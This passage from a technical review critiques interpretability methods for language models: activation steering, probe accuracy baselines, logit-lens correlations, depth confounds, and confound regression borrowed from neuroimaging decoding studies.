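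Steering along the direction did not control the bets either. At every strength, the median change was zero, and the average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs whether the steering was towards "settled" or "open". Walsh and Barkett argue that if the steering had merely been too weak, its effect would still have changed sign when the steering did.

The pushes may still have been too weak for the null result to be conclusive. If Walsh and Barkett measured projections on the normalised direction, the two versions of a betting prompt differed by 137 units on average. The strongest push was 150 units, and the only negative push was 50 units, about a third of the natural difference. They also steered only the last token at one layer of one model, and they limit the null result to that set-up.

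Billa reports a similar gap between what a probe can read and what steering can change. A logistic regression probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering at early layers had no effect. For questions about sequences such as the months, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the probability of the target answer by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the layer where steering worked best.

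However, the probe's accuracy needs a baseline. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer. If the probe had to separate these from the rest, as Billa's explanation suggests, always guessing "the rest" would be right 97.7% of the time. High accuracy would then be no evidence that the early layers contain the answer. AUC would have been a better measure, because constant guessing scores 0.5 regardless of the groups' sizes.

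Billa proposes the logit lens as a better guide to where steering will work, since steering has to change the model's output. Across 24 concepts with matched prompts, the logit lens's peak accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Among concepts with a peak accuracy above 10%, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the five models and at least 0.84 in the other three. Logit-lens accuracy also doesn't guarantee that steering will work. In Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens was right on 26.5% of odd-or-even questions, but steering changed the answer's probability by at most 0.006. The steering vector favoured thousands of other tokens over the target answer.

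### Depth as a confound

The logit lens and steering both work better in later layers, so they could be correlated just because both depend on depth. Billa ran three tests of this on the original five groups of questions, where the correlation across layers was 0.777.

- Controlling for the layer number reduced the correlation to 0.507. It was still significant in four of the five groups, but not for geography.
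- Billa shuffled the steering effects between layers within each group 10,000 times, and no shuffle produced a correlation as high as the original.
- Among the layers where the logit lens was right at least sometimes, its accuracy still had a positive correlation with the steering effect, while the layer number did not distinguish effective layers from ineffective ones.

Shuffling does not control for depth, because it destroys any trend across layers, so two measures that rose with depth for unrelated reasons would also pass. Controlling for the layer number is better but removes only a straight-line trend, and both measures stay near zero for most of the network before rising sharply. Suppose two measures are zero in the first 18 layers and then rise by the same amount at each layer. Depth alone determines both, but subtracting a straight line leaves the same pattern in each, so their adjusted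 correlation is 1. The last test is more convincing because it leaves out the long flat stretch. The comparison between concepts is also more convincing, because each concept contributes only its best result.

Macar and colleagues' comparison has the same confound, because the features come from later layers than the concept vectors. Later layers should predict the answer better under almost any mechanism. Fitting both a linear and a nonlinear regression to the concept vectors would remove the difference in depth.

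### Regressing out a confound

Another approach is to remove the confound from the data and see whether the rest still predicts the behaviour. Neuroscientists do this when they use machine learning to read information from brain scans. A program that identifies a person's gender from a scan may rely on overall brain size, which is larger in men on average. To prevent this, researchers fit each measurement x in the scan to brain size c by linear regression, and keep only what is left:

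x′ = x − cβ

where β is the fitted slope. For concept injection, c could be how far each vector shifts the model towards "yes" on unrelated questions. If the corrected vectors still predicted detection, a general push towards "yes" would not be the whole explanation.

In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) used scans of 217 people and simulated data, and found that this correction can push accuracy significantly below chance. This happens when researchers fit β to the whole data set before dividing it into training and test parts. The correction makes x′ exactly uncorrelated with c across the whole sample, so any chance correlation between them in the training part must come with an opposite one in the test part.

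The effect is easiest to see when the confound and the target are the same. Suppose the corrected measurements are 1 and −1 for two men and 1 and −1 for two women, so the group averages are equal. If we test on the man with 1 and the woman with −1, the classifier trains on the man with −1 and the woman with 1. It learns that women have higher values and gets both test cases wrong. Averaged over all four ways of testing on one man and one woman, its accuracy is 25%, although the measurement contains no information about gender.

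Snoek and colleagues found that estimating β from the training part alone and applying it to both parts removed the bias. *Family lexicon*, a study of how the brain represents familiar people and places, uses the same procedure to control for the length of their names. Two simpler remedies do not work. Adding brain size as another input tends to raise accuracy without revealing what the classifier relies on. Dropping people until brain size no longer correlates with gender makes accuracy too high, because it tends to remove the cases that are hardest to classify.

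The same bias can affect tests of a single direction. If a researcher computes the difference in means from all 500 concepts and removes it from every vector, the two groups have identical averages. A cross-validated linear probe will then tend to score below chance, which could hide a real signal in the remainder. Computing the direction from the training concepts alone avoids this bias, but *LEACE* proves that it leaves a linear probe nothing useful to learn. The probe would fail because of the method, so only a nonlinear probe or an intervention can test what the remainder contributes.

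Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2018), in *The same analysis approach*, recommend a general check for such problems: rerunning the whole analysis on control variables and simulated data. For concept injection, a researcher could simulate detection rates that depend on a single projection of the real concept vectors, add the sampling noise of 100 trials, and compare the same linear and nonlinear predictors. If the nonlinear predictor also did better on the simulated rates, its advantage on Gemma's real detection rates would not be evidence against a single direction.
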